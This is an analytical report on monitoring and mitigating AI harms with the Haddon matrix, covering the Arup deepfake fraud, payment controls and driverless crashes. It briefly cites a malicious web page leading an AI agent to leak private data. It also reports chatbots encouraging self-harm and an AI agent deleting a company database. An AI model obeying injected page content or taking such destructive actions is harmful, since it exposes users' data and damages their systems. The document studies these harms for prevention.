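A bigger problem is that dependence may not be a harm at all. Parikh and colleagues treat it as one of five dimensions of a person's contact with AI, along with access, the choice of tools, the intensity of use and its purpose. People can rely heavily on a chatbot and be fine, as they can with glasses. Moderate use could even help a person's health, while extreme use could damage it. Under the rule for hosts, dependence belongs in the matrix only when it leaves the user worse off. This is difficult to show because chatbots change between measurements,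 and because depressed teenagers may turn to chatbots for support, which would make chatbots look harmful even if they weren't.

### Three other ways to order the causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sorts the causes of incidents into three groups. *System factors* come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, learning methods, standing instructions and surrounding code. *Contextual factors* come from the situation, including the task, the tools and the information available. *Cognitive errors* are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. System and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which lead to the incident.

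When a malicious web page gets an AI agent to leak private information, for example, poor input filtering is a system factor and the page is a contextual one. The developer can improve the filter, and the company using the agent can block the page. This detail is very helpful for filling in the pre-event cells of the vehicle and technical-environment columns. But all three groups of factors are causes of the incident, so the scheme is less useful for limiting the damage after the information has leaked.

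*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a 2024 paper by Jamie Bernardi and others, is closer to the matrix's rows. It divides measures into those that avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it or remedy its effects. For a deepfake fraud, the threat of prosecution might help to avoid it, a call to a known number would defend against it, and recovering the money would remedy it. The paper is about how society can cope with AI capabilities that are already spreading, so changes to the AI system itself are mostly outside its scope. The matrix covers both those changes and society's adaptations, which matters when a developer could fix a problem more cheaply than thousands of companies could adapt to it.

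Parikh and colleagues instead sort people's contact with AI, using a distinction from air pollution research. *Personal* exposure comes from choosing to use an AI system, such as asking a chatbot about a symptom. *Ambient* exposure comes from a person's surroundings. For example, an algorithm may decide the insurance claim of someone who has never opened a chatbot. The two can overlap, because a person who scrolls through health advice has chosen to read it but hasn't chosen how an algorithm ranked it. One person's use can also change what other people see.

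This distinction fills a gap in the matrix, which doesn't record whether the host chose the contact. Neither the pedestrian in the crash nor the company in Singapore did, and teaching people to use AI more carefully would not have helped them. Parikh and colleagues suggest regulation for ambient exposure, and education and behaviour change for personal exposure. That division seems too neat for chatbots, since a regulator can require safer defaults for people who chose to use them, just as airbags protect people who chose to drive.

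None of the three schemes covers both when a measure acts and what it acts on, so they are more useful for filling in parts of the matrix than for replacing it.

### Why incident counts need a denominator

A completed matrix doesn't show whether a harm is becoming more common. For that, an analyst needs to know the *exposure*, which *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* defines as the opportunity for harm to occur. Depending on the harm, exposure might be measured in miles driven, conversations held or payments made.

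Suppose people use an AI system 100,000 times in one year and 400,000 times in the next, and the number of incidents rises from 10 to 20:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Incidents | 10 | 20 |
| Incidents per 100,000 uses | 10 | 5 |

The number of incidents has doubled, but the system is half as dangerous per use. A hospital needs to know that there are twice as many victims, while a regulator deciding whether the latest version is safer needs the number of incidents per use.

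Incident databases add another complication, because they contain only the incidents that somebody noticed and reported:

recorded incidents = exposure × incidents per use × share of incidents recorded

If a database picked up three of the ten incidents in the first year and twelve of the twenty in the second, its count would quadruple while the rate per use halved. If it picked up the same share of incidents every year, the undercount would cancel out in a comparison between years, but that share is unlikely to stay constant when public interest in AI is changing quickly.

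*A pragmatic classification framework* describes six filters that a harm must pass to enter a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, make a record and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the incident has to meet the database's definition. If half of all incidents passed each filter, fewer than two in a hundred would get through all six. A fatal driverless crash will pass nearly all of them. Growing dependence on a chatbot may fail at the first, since the user may not notice it and there may be no single newsworthy event.

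The paper first defines its measure as the number of harmful events in a given period among a given group of people or systems with a given opportunity for harm. This comes close to specifying the host, the exposure and the event. The paper then compares the change in harm with the change in exposure. If harm grows by a factor of 1.9 while exposure grows by a factor of 3.3, the rate of harm per unit of exposure is multiplied by 1.9/3.3, or about 0.58, a fall of 42 percent.

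The table shows results for four harms in the United States. The figures compare 2024 with 2025, except for arrests, where the evidence is patchier.

| Harm | Change in harm | Change in exposure | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless crashes with injury or property damage | 537 to 1,021 reports | About 57 million to 187 million miles | Down about 42% |
| Chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it | About 2.4 million to 4 million conversations | About 4 million to 12 million conversations on the subject | Down about 44% |
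| Deepfake investment scams | 48,000 to 73,000 complaints about investment fraud of all kinds | Unknown number of attempts | Unknown |
| Wrongful arrests after face-recognition errors | A handful of documented cases a year | Police use rising by an unknown amount | Unknown |

The driverless figures are the most reliable, because companies must report these crashes to the federal government, but the mileage for 2025 is an estimate. The paper scales up published totals for Waymo, the largest operator, using two figures for Waymo's share of the industry, 49 and 68 percent, and averages the results. Using 49 percent alone gives about 234 million miles and 4.4 crashes per million miles, while 68 percent gives about 137 million miles and 7.5 crashes per million. The rate fell from 9.4 in 2024 under either figure, though the size of the fall is quite uncertain.

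A lower rate could mean that the software improved or that companies added miles on easier roads. The paper calls the combination of rising exposure and a falling rate "mitigating" and says it suggests that safeguards are working, which is only one possible explanation. Miles driven also describe the car's exposure better than the pedestrian's, because a mile on a motorway counts the same as a mile past a school, where pedestrians are more likely to be.

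The chatbot estimate is much weaker. No company publishes a count of these conversations, so the calculation relies on OpenAI's statement that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It then applies OpenAI's test results for successive models, in which the share of undesirable replies fell from roughly 60 percent to 8 percent by late 2025. The fall in the rate therefore comes from OpenAI's tests, not from an independent count of what happened to users.

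OpenAI ran those tests on conversations it called challenging, so the absolute numbers may well be too high. The calculation also assumes that rival chatbots behaved like ChatGPT. After accounting for uncertainty, the paper gives only a 59 percent probability to its conclusion that exposure rose while the rate fell.

The measured rate of deepfake scams can depend heavily on the denominator. Complaints about investment fraud rose by about half. The rate per American adult online also rose by about half, because the number of adults online barely changed. But if scammers made three times as many attempts, the success rate per attempt halved. Nobody knows how many attempts there were, because scammers don't report them and people rarely report the ones that fail. Many victims don't complain either. The paper cites older surveys in which only about 5 percent of fraud victims had complained to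 a government body or a consumer organisation.

Whether the rate of an AI harm can be calculated seems to depend less on whether anyone meant harm than on whether someone has to keep records. The paper concludes that intentional harms are especially hard to monitor, which is plausible because companies have to log their cars' miles and criminals don't keep such records. But the paper couldn't classify wrongful arrests after face-recognition errors either, and those are unintended. Seven federal agencies ran about 60,000 face-recognition searches over several years, but there is no systematic count for state and local police, who do most of this work.

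### Reading trends from the news

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tried to find out what can be learned when such records don't exist. Health agencies often have incomplete case counts during an epidemic, so they describe its stage instead of giving a precise rate. Abraham and colleagues propose six stages for AI harms:

- no recorded incidents;
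- rare incidents;
- rapid growth without effective controls;
- a persistently high level without effective controls;
- a persistent but lower level, with controls that work;
- rare incidents, with controls that work.

These stages describe how common a type of harm is over the years, whereas Haddon's three phases divide a single incident. A type of harm can be in its most dangerous stage while most of the useful measures are still in the post-event phase.

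Driverless cars offered a rare chance to check the method, because California requires companies to report every collision during testing. Abraham and colleagues assigned a stage to each month twice, once from news-based entries in the AI Incident Database and once from the official reports. Over 85 months, the two versions agreed 15.3 percent of the time. Chance alone would have produced agreement 9.7 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.062:

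(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Part of this poor result was unavoidable. The news-based record had no incidents in 46 of the months, more than half of those compared, while the official record had collisions in every month, so the two could not agree in those 46. In the remaining 39 months they agreed 13 times, which is better but still not good enough to guide policy. The sources also differ in coverage, since the database includes crashes outside California and crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, and the media tend to ignore minor collisions.

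News-based incidents per mile driven trended downward, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). The federal crash reports are better evidence that the rate has fallen.

Abraham and colleagues then read the news reports themselves and identified three turning points: Waymo's first recorded incident in February 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after an incident in October 2023. They conclude that informed people can find changes that the statistics miss. The evidence is promising but weak, because they already knew the official record and didn't test an independent panel. All three turning points are changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how safe each car was.

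There is no official record of deepfakes to check against. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They adjusted the monthly counts for public attention, measured by Google searches for "deepfake", and for the availability of tools, measured by the stars given to eight popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The raw counts stayed near zero until 2023, but the adjusted series shifted upwards in March 2022 and remained higher for all 43 months to the end of the data.

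The shift is fairly robust, since it appeared under a range of statistical settings. Its meaning is less certain because GitHub stars are a poor measure of exposure. They reflect interest in free software rather than the number of deepfakes made, and they leave out commercial services. If the use of deepfakes grew much faster than the stars did, the harm per deepfake could have fallen after March 2022. The result is good evidence that reported incidents outgrew both public attention and interest in these tools, but it doesn't show that each deepfake became more dangerous.

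Assigning a stage is also partly a matter of judgement. Under the paper's six-stage rules, the period since March 2022 falls in the stage where controls are working. Abraham and colleagues describe it as uncontrolled, because they know of no outside measure that has lastingly reduced the risk from deepfakes. They may be right, but a regulator using only the incident data would have concluded that controls were working.

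## Deepfake payment fraud mapped phase by phase

Payment fraud suits the Haddon matrix better than most AI harms because it has a fairly clear beginning, when the false instruction arrives, and a fairly clear end, when the money is released. One of the best-documented cases is the fraud on Arup, a British engineering firm, in January 2024.

### The fraud on Arup

In mid-January a finance employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a message that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. The message was about a secret transaction, according to the South China Morning Post. Fortune (2024) reports that the employee was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside after joining a video call with people who appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues. Hong Kong police said victims of earlier frauds had met a single impostor on screen. The South China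 Morning Post's *Everyone looked real* quotes the officer in charge as saying that everyone else on this call was fake.

The fraudsters had recorded the video call in advance, according to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024. Police believe they made it from videos of the officer that anyone could download. Nobody on the call interacted with the employee. The fake officer gave instructions and ended the meeting on a pretext, and the fraudsters then sent payment details by instant message. The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million* reports that they also contacted other Hong Kong staff by WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video.

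Within about a week, the employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to five local bank accounts. He learned it was a fraud after raising the matter with headquarters, Dezeen reports. All 15 transfers had gone through by the time police heard about it on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024). In its reply five months later, the government said the investigation was still open and mentioned no recovered money.

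Arup said the fraud had not affected its financial stability and that nobody had broken into its systems. Its chief information officer, Rob Greig, suggested the term "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *This engineering firm was hit by a deepfake fraud*. Even excellent network security might not prevent a fraud like this.

The employee would have prevented the whole loss if he had put his question to headquarters before the first transfer. Asking before any later transfer could still have reduced it. If the 15 payments were about equal, stopping after the third would have saved about HK$160 million, most of the money.

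The method worked again even though police had described the fraud to the press less than four months earlier. On 20 May 2024, an employee of a multinational trading company received a WhatsApp message from another fake chief financial officer in Britain. After a video meeting of nearly 30 minutes, the company lost almost HK$4 million.

### What the official figures count

Official figures on AI-enabled fraud differ enormously, mainly because they count different things:

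| Source and period | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| FBI, 2025 | 22,364 complaints, $893 million | Internet crime complaints that refer to AI |
| FBI, 2025 | 135 complaints, $30 million | The part of this total that concerns business email compromise |
| UK Finance, 2025 | 197 cases, £5.6 million | Payments after someone impersonated a senior executive, with or without AI |
| Hong Kong police, 2023 to May 2024 | 3 cases, about HK$204 million | Frauds in which police identified deepfake technology |

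The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records just over a million complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, with $20.9 billion in reported losses. Complaints that mention AI make up about 2 percent of the total and account for $893 million, or about 4 percent, of the losses. Investment scams account for 71 percent of that $893 million, so the figure is a poor measure of losses at companies tricked by fake executives.

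Business email compromise is the closest heading to the Arup case, since it includes frauds by phone and virtual meeting despite its name. Only 135 of its 24,768 complaints mention AI, and they account for 1 percent of its $3.05 billion in losses. Some of these cases may have involved an AI-written email and no deepfake. But a victim who never realised that a voice was fake would not have mentioned AI. The FBI likewise thinks many victims of investment scams don't know how much AI was involved.

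The count could also be too high in places, because a complaint about a bogus investment platform that merely advertised "AI trading" would contain a reference to AI. The FBI did not record this category in 2023 or 2024, so the new figures can't show a trend.

The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, which represents banks and other financial firms, sorts fraud by how the criminal tricked the victim. A forged email and a deepfake of the same chief executive therefore both count as "CEO fraud". The report's foreword says that losses from CEO fraud fell to a record low in 2025, but they were lower in 2020, at £4.8 million. The number of cases did reach a record low, after falling 29 percent in a year.

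That fall is hard to reconcile with the idea that deepfakes have caused a surge in executive impersonation in Britain, but it doesn't show that the threat is small. The average loss was about £28,000, and a single loss the size of Arup's would have been more than three times the year's total. UK Finance also leaves out failed attempts, so we can't tell from its figures whether criminals tried less often or companies stopped more attempts.

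Hong Kong's three cases show the same difficulty. The legislator had asked about a study that reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in early 2024. The police had recorded one case that quarter, and it was one of the largest anywhere.

### The matrix for a deepfake fraud

The table lists the main measures against a fraud like the one on Arup. The company's payment rules appear under the host because the company can change them itself. The words in brackets give the basis for each entry. "Data" means official or industry figures, "test" means a trial of the measure, "case" means the measure worked or failed in a documented fraud, and "estimate" means a summary figure. "Reasoned" means the entry is inferred only from how the fraud works, with no results cited here.

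| | Host (the company and its staff) | Injury agent and vehicle (the false instruction, the fraudster, the deepfake) | Technical environment (accounts and payment systems) | Social environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pre-event** | Limit what one person can pay (reasoned); publish fewer recordings of executives (reasoned) | Safeguards in voice-cloning products (reasoned); screening of scam adverts (test) | Checks on people who open bank accounts (case) | Publicity about the method (case, unsuccessful); a culture in which staff can question an executive (reasoned) |
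| **Event** | Call back on a known number (case); second approval by someone outside the call (reasoned) | Recognition by people and by software (estimate) | Payee name checks and warnings (data, weak); payment delays (reasoned) | Bank staff who stop a payment and call the police (data) |
| **Post-event** | Report the loss at once (case); support the employee who paid (reasoned) | Block the fraudster's numbers and warn other staff (reasoned) | Recall the payment, freeze the receiving account (data) | Reimbursement (data); police cooperation across borders (case) |

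A measure can fill a cell in the matrix and still be nearly useless. Several of the best-known measures against deepfakes are in cells where they would have done little for Arup, while some of the simplest payment controls would probably have saved most of the money.

### Before the first message

Criminals need material to copy, a tool to copy it with and somewhere to receive the money. In Arup's case the material was already public. A company could publish fewer videos of its executives, but it can't easily withdraw existing ones, and senior people often have to speak in public. Publishing fewer videos seems most realistic for finance staff and others whose jobs don't require them to be recognisable.

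A voice-cloning product can require the speaker to read out a new sentence before it copies the voice. This would block someone who has only a downloaded clip, as long as the product can detect whether the new recording is genuine. But a criminal can switch to a competitor or to free software, which is a simple form of displacement. The fraudsters in the Arup case also needed moving faces, which a safeguard for voices alone would not block.

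Advertising matters much more in investment fraud than in executive impersonation, where the fraudster usually contacts an employee directly. In "authorised push payment" fraud, criminals trick people into sending money themselves. UK Finance reports that 66 percent of these cases in 2025 began online, and they caused 32 percent of the losses. Another 17 percent began by phone or text but caused 28 percent of the losses. The figures are based on what victims told their banks, and victims don't always know where a fraud began.

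In one test, UK Finance shared intelligence with a large online platform, which then detected 30 percent more fraudulent adverts. This is encouraging, but detecting more adverts doesn't necessarily prevent much fraud, and the report doesn't estimate how much less money people lost. It also doesn't give the starting detection rate, so the platform could have gone from catching 10 percent of fraudulent adverts to 13 percent, or from 70 percent to 91 percent.

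Between November 2023 and May 2024, Hong Kong police learned of 21 deepfake videos that impersonated officials or celebrities, and platforms removed all of them on request. The police had no reports of anyone losing money directly because of these videos. Fast removal may explain that, but victims may also have failed to report their losses, or nobody may have believed the videos.

Receiving accounts are a better target because criminals need one no matter how they deceive the victim. Ma's *Hong Kong police arrest 71 over stooge accounts* describes arrests over accounts that had received HK$214 million. In the largest case, a senior director sent HK$134 million to criminals impersonating her chief executive. In Britain in 2025, UK Finance counted 12,438 disrupted money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts. These figures don't show how much fraud the arrests or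 disruptions prevented, since a gang that loses one account may use another.

Criminals can use deepfakes at this step too. In the first deepfake case that Hong Kong police solved, a gang used stolen identities and a face-swapping program to apply for online loans, and obtained about HK$200,000 before police arrested nine people. BioCatch, a company that sells fraud detection to banks, warns in the UK Finance report that criminals now use deepfakes to open accounts. A bank may find it easier to spot a fake here than an employee on a video call would, because it can give every applicant the same test and has no reason to hurry.

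Limits on payment authority are the least technical measure in this row and perhaps the most valuable. One Arup employee was able to send HK$200 million in a week. If he could have sent only HK$20 million a week to new accounts without further approval, the loss would have been at most a tenth as large, unless the fraudsters had also deceived whoever could lift the limit. Such limits can delay legitimate payments, and businesses often need to make large payments quickly. UK Finance says this need also makes it hard for banks to spot a fraudulent business payment among the genuine ones.

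### Between the message and the payment

Many people first think of preventing the fraud by recognising the deepfake. The World Economic Forum's *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive* (2025) puts people's accuracy at 55 to 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy surely depends on the recording and on how well the viewer knows the person.

Even 60 percent accuracy would be of little practical use to a finance department. Suppose someone is right 60 percent of the time about both real and fake calls, and one call in 1,000 is fake. Over 1,000 calls, this person would wrongly suspect about 400 genuine ones and still have a 40 percent chance of missing the fake.

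Software has a similar problem outside the laboratory. ThePrint, in an article with much the same text, says the accuracy of leading detectors falls by 45 to 50 percent on real-world deepfakes. If that is a relative fall, a detector with 96 percent accuracy in the laboratory would be right about half the time in use, no better than chance. Both figures are summaries of other people's research, so they justify caution more than they measure any one product.

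Some detection tools also protect a different step. British banks use software that recognises customers by voice, and UK Finance considers it effective against criminals who phone the bank pretending to be a customer. Losses from telephone banking fraud fell by 53 percent in 2025, to £7.9 million, though fewer people were using telephone banking. The software wouldn't have helped Arup, because the person who authorised the payments was a genuine employee.

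Asking the caller to do something is more promising than watching closely. Hong Kong police suggest asking the person to turn their head, or asking questions to check their identity. Either test would probably have exposed the Arup call, since a recording can't respond. Both would be less reliable against a fraudster who alters his own face and voice live, and both require a junior employee to interrupt what looks like a meeting of senior managers.

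An employee who calls the executive back on a known number doesn't need to judge whether the video is real, because the genuine executive can say whether he asked for the money. The Arup case is good evidence that this can work, since contact with headquarters exposed the fraud. The call has to go to a number the company already held, because an employee who replies to the original message, or joins another meeting the fraudsters arrange, is asking them to confirm their own story.

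We can't tell from one case how often employees would make the call. They may skip it when they are busy, or when the instruction seems routine or comes with a request for secrecy. A call-back is an active measure, like a seat belt, but a company can make it more passive by having its payment software block a new account until a second employee has entered the result of the call.

Second approval has a similar weakness if both people rely on the same evidence. If each approver would catch half of all false instructions, two judging independently would catch three quarters, but a second who had watched the same deepfake meeting as the first might add almost nothing. In Hong Kong the fraudsters contacted other staff, so a second approver could well have been another target. Someone who hadn't been on the call and checked separately with headquarters would have been a much stronger safeguard.

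Payee checks compare the name a payer enters with the name on the receiving account. UK Finance says these checks and on-screen warnings may help against what it calls malicious redirection, in which a criminal diverts a payment meant for someone else, but it offers no trial to support this. The checks can miss fraud by a fake executive. If a fake chief financial officer tells an employee to pay an unfamiliar company, and the account really is in that company's name, the names will match.

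The British data are at best weak evidence that warnings reduce fraud. Cases in which criminals impersonated the police or a bank fell from 29,406 in 2021 to 6,016 in 2025, and losses fell by 60 percent. UK Finance thinks advertising campaigns and warnings during payment are the likely reason. But every bank's customers saw the campaigns, criminals' preferences may have changed, and UK Finance has no comparison group to separate these explanations.

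Criminals may also have moved to other frauds. Losses from malicious redirection fell by about £21 million between 2024 and 2025, while losses from frauds in which victims meant to pay the person who defrauded them, such as bogus investments and romance scams, rose by £113 million. Even if displacement accounted for the whole fall, it would explain less than a fifth of the rise. But annual totals can't rule out that displacement cancelled the whole benefit of the better controls. Some of the losses reported in 2025 also occurred in earlier years, because people can take a long time to discover an investment scam.

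A payment delay helps only if someone discovers the fraud before the delay ends. In the Singapore fraud of March 2025, the finance director became suspicious the day after he paid, when the criminals asked for more, so a two-day hold might have made a recovery unnecessary. Arup's employee made the payments over about a week. If the employee had spread them evenly over seven days and discovered the fraud just after the last one, a one-day hold would have stopped only the final day's payments, about HK$29 million of the HK$200 million.

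A delay becomes much more useful when it triggers a check. If Arup's bank had held the first payment and notified headquarters in London, somebody there could have stopped all 15. The notice would have had to go to a person, not just to the account that made the payment. Criminals could respond by asking for smaller sums or using older accounts, but either would make the fraud slower and less profitable.

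The best figures on stopping payments in person come from Britain's Banking Protocol, under which branch staff learn to spot warning signs and call the police. UK Finance credits it with preventing £58.8 million of fraud in 2025 from 12,034 emergency calls, or nearly £5,000 a call. In one case, two customers who had already paid a roofing company £16,000 came to take out another £15,000 while the roofers waited outside in a van. The total is accurate only if all the money would otherwise have been lost, which may be roughly right for people already at the counter. Companies seldom make payments at a counter, so the protocol would not have stopped Arup's.

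### After the money has gone

Once a bank has released the money, recovering it depends largely on how quickly someone reports the fraud and whether the receiving bank will act. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* describes the US process. If a complaint meets the criteria, a specialist team sends the transaction details to a contact at the receiving bank and asks it to freeze the account. The team can then follow the money into a second account and make the same request there. For payments abroad, the team works with the US Treasury's financial crime unit, FBI offices overseas and foreign police.

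In 2025 the team handled 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion and got $679 million frozen, or 58 percent of the total. This is the strongest evidence in the matrix for a single measure, but it probably overstates an ordinary victim's chances because the team acts on selected complaints. Even if all 3,900 incidents had been business email compromise, they would cover fewer than one in six of that year's complaints about it. Frozen money also still has to be returned to its owner.

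Recovery in other cases varies widely. British victims of fraudsters posing as executives got back only 20 percent of their losses in 2025, including any bank refunds. In the Singapore case, police in two cities secured the money within two days of the payment. According to a later Hong Kong government statement, another Singaporean company lost US$36 million in April 2026 after criminals took over a messaging account. The criminals converted about half of it into stablecoins, a form of cryptocurrency, and spread it across several digital wallets, but police still intercepted US$20 million. Arup reported its loss after a week of transfers. That delay may well be why its case didn't end in a similar recovery, though the public record doesn't confirm this.

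Freezing one account can also prevent the next fraud. In March 2025 a pensioner in Missouri sent more than $1.3 million to a fake account while buying a property. The FBI's team had the account frozen. In April a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier warning, the receiving bank asked the sending bank whether the instructions were genuine, and the sending bank recalled the money. The freeze, a post-event measure in the pensioner's case, also served as an event-phase measure in the city's.

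The owner of that account turned out to be another victim. Criminals had overpaid him and told him to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. A temporary freeze protected all three victims, including him, but a bank that waited for proof of guilt before freezing an account would have been too slow.

Who asks for the freeze also matters. In August 2025, a couple buying a house lost $449,000 to criminals posing as their lawyers. They told their bank, and their real lawyers tried unsuccessfully to contact the receiving bank. The FBI's team then asked for a freeze, and the full amount was still in the account. A company would do well to find out in advance whom to call, because its own bank may not reach the right person.

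Reimbursement helps victims but recovers nothing from the criminals. The UK's Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that banks have returned £316 million to victims since October 2024 under a compulsory scheme, or 88 percent of the losses it covers. The scheme pays up to £85,000 a claim. It covers only payments within Britain by individuals, or by charities and small businesses with annual income below £1 million, so a firm like Arup would have got nothing from it.

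A common worry is that compensation will make people careless. The regulator sees no sign that customers have become significantly less cautious. Its evidence is that banks rejected only about 3 percent of claims because the customer hadn't taken enough care. That is some reassurance, but the figure measures how banks decide claims, and customers could take somewhat less care and still meet the standard.

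Support for victims includes more than money. Through Operation Level Up, the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, and 78 percent of them didn't yet know they were being defrauded. The bureau estimates that this saved them $226 million, assuming they would have kept paying. It also referred 38 people to a specialist for suicide intervention. An employee who has just lost millions of an employer's money could need similar help. Recovering the money depends on the employee reporting the loss quickly, and fear of blame is a reason to delay. A company that promises not to punish employees who report promptly might therefore recover more, though this too is only an inference.

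### The same payment made by honest mistake

Now suppose a payment goes wrong by accident. An AI agent that pays a company's suppliers takes an account number from the wrong line of a genuine invoice and sends HK$13 million, about the size of an average Arup transfer, to an unrelated business. A tired clerk could make the same mistake. The injury agent is a false instruction to pay, as it was in the fraud.

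| Measure | Deepfake fraud | Honest mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer recordings, cloning safeguards, advert screening | May help a little | Drop out |
| Deepfake detection | Unreliable | Drops out |
| Checks on people who open accounts | Help | Drop out, since the account is genuine |
| Limit on what one person or AI agent can pay | Works | Works |
| Call-back on a known number | Works if the number is independent | Works if the caller reads out the account details |
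| Second approval | Works if the approver wasn't on the call | Works if the approver looks at the invoice |
| Payee name check | Often fails | Works well against a wrong number |
| Payment delay | Works if someone checks in time | Works if someone checks in time |
| Recall by the bank | Works if fast | Works, usually with less urgency |
| Freeze through the FBI's team | Works in many cases | Drops out |
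| UK reimbursement scheme | Covers some victims | Drops out |
| Support for the employee | Helps | Helps, if there is an employee |

As expected, every measure aimed at the deepfake or the fraudster drops out. All the payment controls in the event row remain, as do the limit on payment authority and the bank's recall. Runyan's matrix for workplace violence showed much the same pattern.

The shared measures need some adjustment to work against both fraud and accident. To detect a fraud, the person making a call-back can ask, "Did you ask for this payment?" But if an AI agent has misread the account number on a genuine invoice, the supplier will truthfully answer yes, and the money will still go to the wrong place. The caller also has to ask, "Is this your account number?" Asking both questions takes a few extra seconds, but a fraud team writing the procedure might include only the first, and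 an accounts team only the second.

The payee check works better against the mistake than against the fraud. The AI agent would enter the supplier's name with another company's account number, and the name entered would not match the name on the account. A misread number is very unlikely to belong to an account with the right name, but a fraudster can avoid a mismatch by giving the true name on the account. The check still fails if the agent picks the wrong supplier and enters its details correctly. It protects more if a mismatch blocks the payment than if it produces a message that the agent can dismiss.

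AI agents also change which payment limits and second approvals are useful. The Arup employee needed a week for 15 transfers, but software could make them in seconds, so a limit on each payment would do little without a limit on the daily total. A second AI agent that approves payments by reading the same invoice with the same model may repeat the first one's error, much as two employees on the same deepfake call might both believe it. A rule that compares the account number with the one on file would be cheaper and more independent than a second agent.

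The effect of delaying payments is harder to compare between fraud and mistakes. Fraudsters often expose themselves by asking for more money, but a mistaken payment may go unnoticed until the real supplier complains that its invoice is overdue. That could take a month, and no company would hold every payment that long. A short delay would help with mistakes only if someone used it to check the day's payments against the invoices. But a business paid by mistake has less reason than a fraudster to hide the money, so a late recall is more likely to succeed.

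The last two measures drop out for a different reason from the rest. A receiving bank could freeze a mistaken payment as easily as a stolen one, but the FBI's team exists to help people who were tricked into sending money, and the British reimbursement scheme covers only customers who were deceived. There are fair reasons for both rules, since police have limited time, an innocent recipient shouldn't lose access to an account over someone else's typing error, and it would be odd to make banks pay for every customer's slip. But a company whose AI agent has just sent HK$13 million by mistake would still benefit from a named contact at the receiving bank who answers the phone. Banks could provide one for any disputed payment and secure the money before asking whether there was fraud.

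The FBI and UK Finance count losses from fraud but not from accidentally misdirected payments. If a payee check stopped 1,000 misdirected payments and ten frauds, their figures would show at most ten fewer frauds. Anyone deciding whether the check was worth its cost would need to ask banks how many misdirected payments it had stopped.

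## Driverless crashes, destructive AI agents, sexualised images and chatbot deaths

Most people would call it an accident when a driverless car crashes or an AI agent deletes a company's database. They would call a sexualised image of a real person misuse. Deaths after long conversations with a chatbot are harder to label, and families and companies are arguing in court about the label.

The matrices below use the same columns and bracketed labels as the one for deepfake fraud. Here, "case" also covers measures that were missing, "test" also covers simulations, and a new label, "alleged", marks a claim in a lawsuit.

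### Two driverless crashes

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h) and killed her. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It labelled her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle in turn. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it couldn't predict that she would walk into the car's path.

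The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then held off braking for one second. Uber had built in this pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Hard braking couldn't, so the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently. Based on the recorded speeds, braking at the software's limit of 0.71 times gravity from the 1.2-second mark would have cut the impact speed to roughly 17 mph, ignoring the delay before the brakes take effect. The car would then have hit her with about a fifth of the energy.

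The Volvo also had its own automatic braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't rank conflicting commands. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account of one disabled emergency brake therefore simplifies what happened. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them, and in the other three the car hit her at under 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, so 17 out of 20 may be too high. But after the crash Uber made Volvo's braking available alongside its own software, so the two systems could be made to work together.

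A human operator was supposed to take over in an emergency. She spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB, which doesn't assign fault, named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's crossing as contributing factors.

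Green objects to this ranking in *Death By Uber 4*, arguing that anyone who has completed the same route 72 times without trouble will inevitably stop paying attention. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019) reports that the NTSB's own chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of company decisions. Uber had removed a second operator from its cars, and it rarely looked at the cabin video that would have shown the remaining operator's distraction.

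In the second crash, on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco who had entered a crosswalk against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and the Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again and dragged her 20 feet (6 metres).

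Cruise (2024) gave a California regulator two reports on the crash, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found that the software had mistaken a frontal collision for a side impact, so the car tried to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

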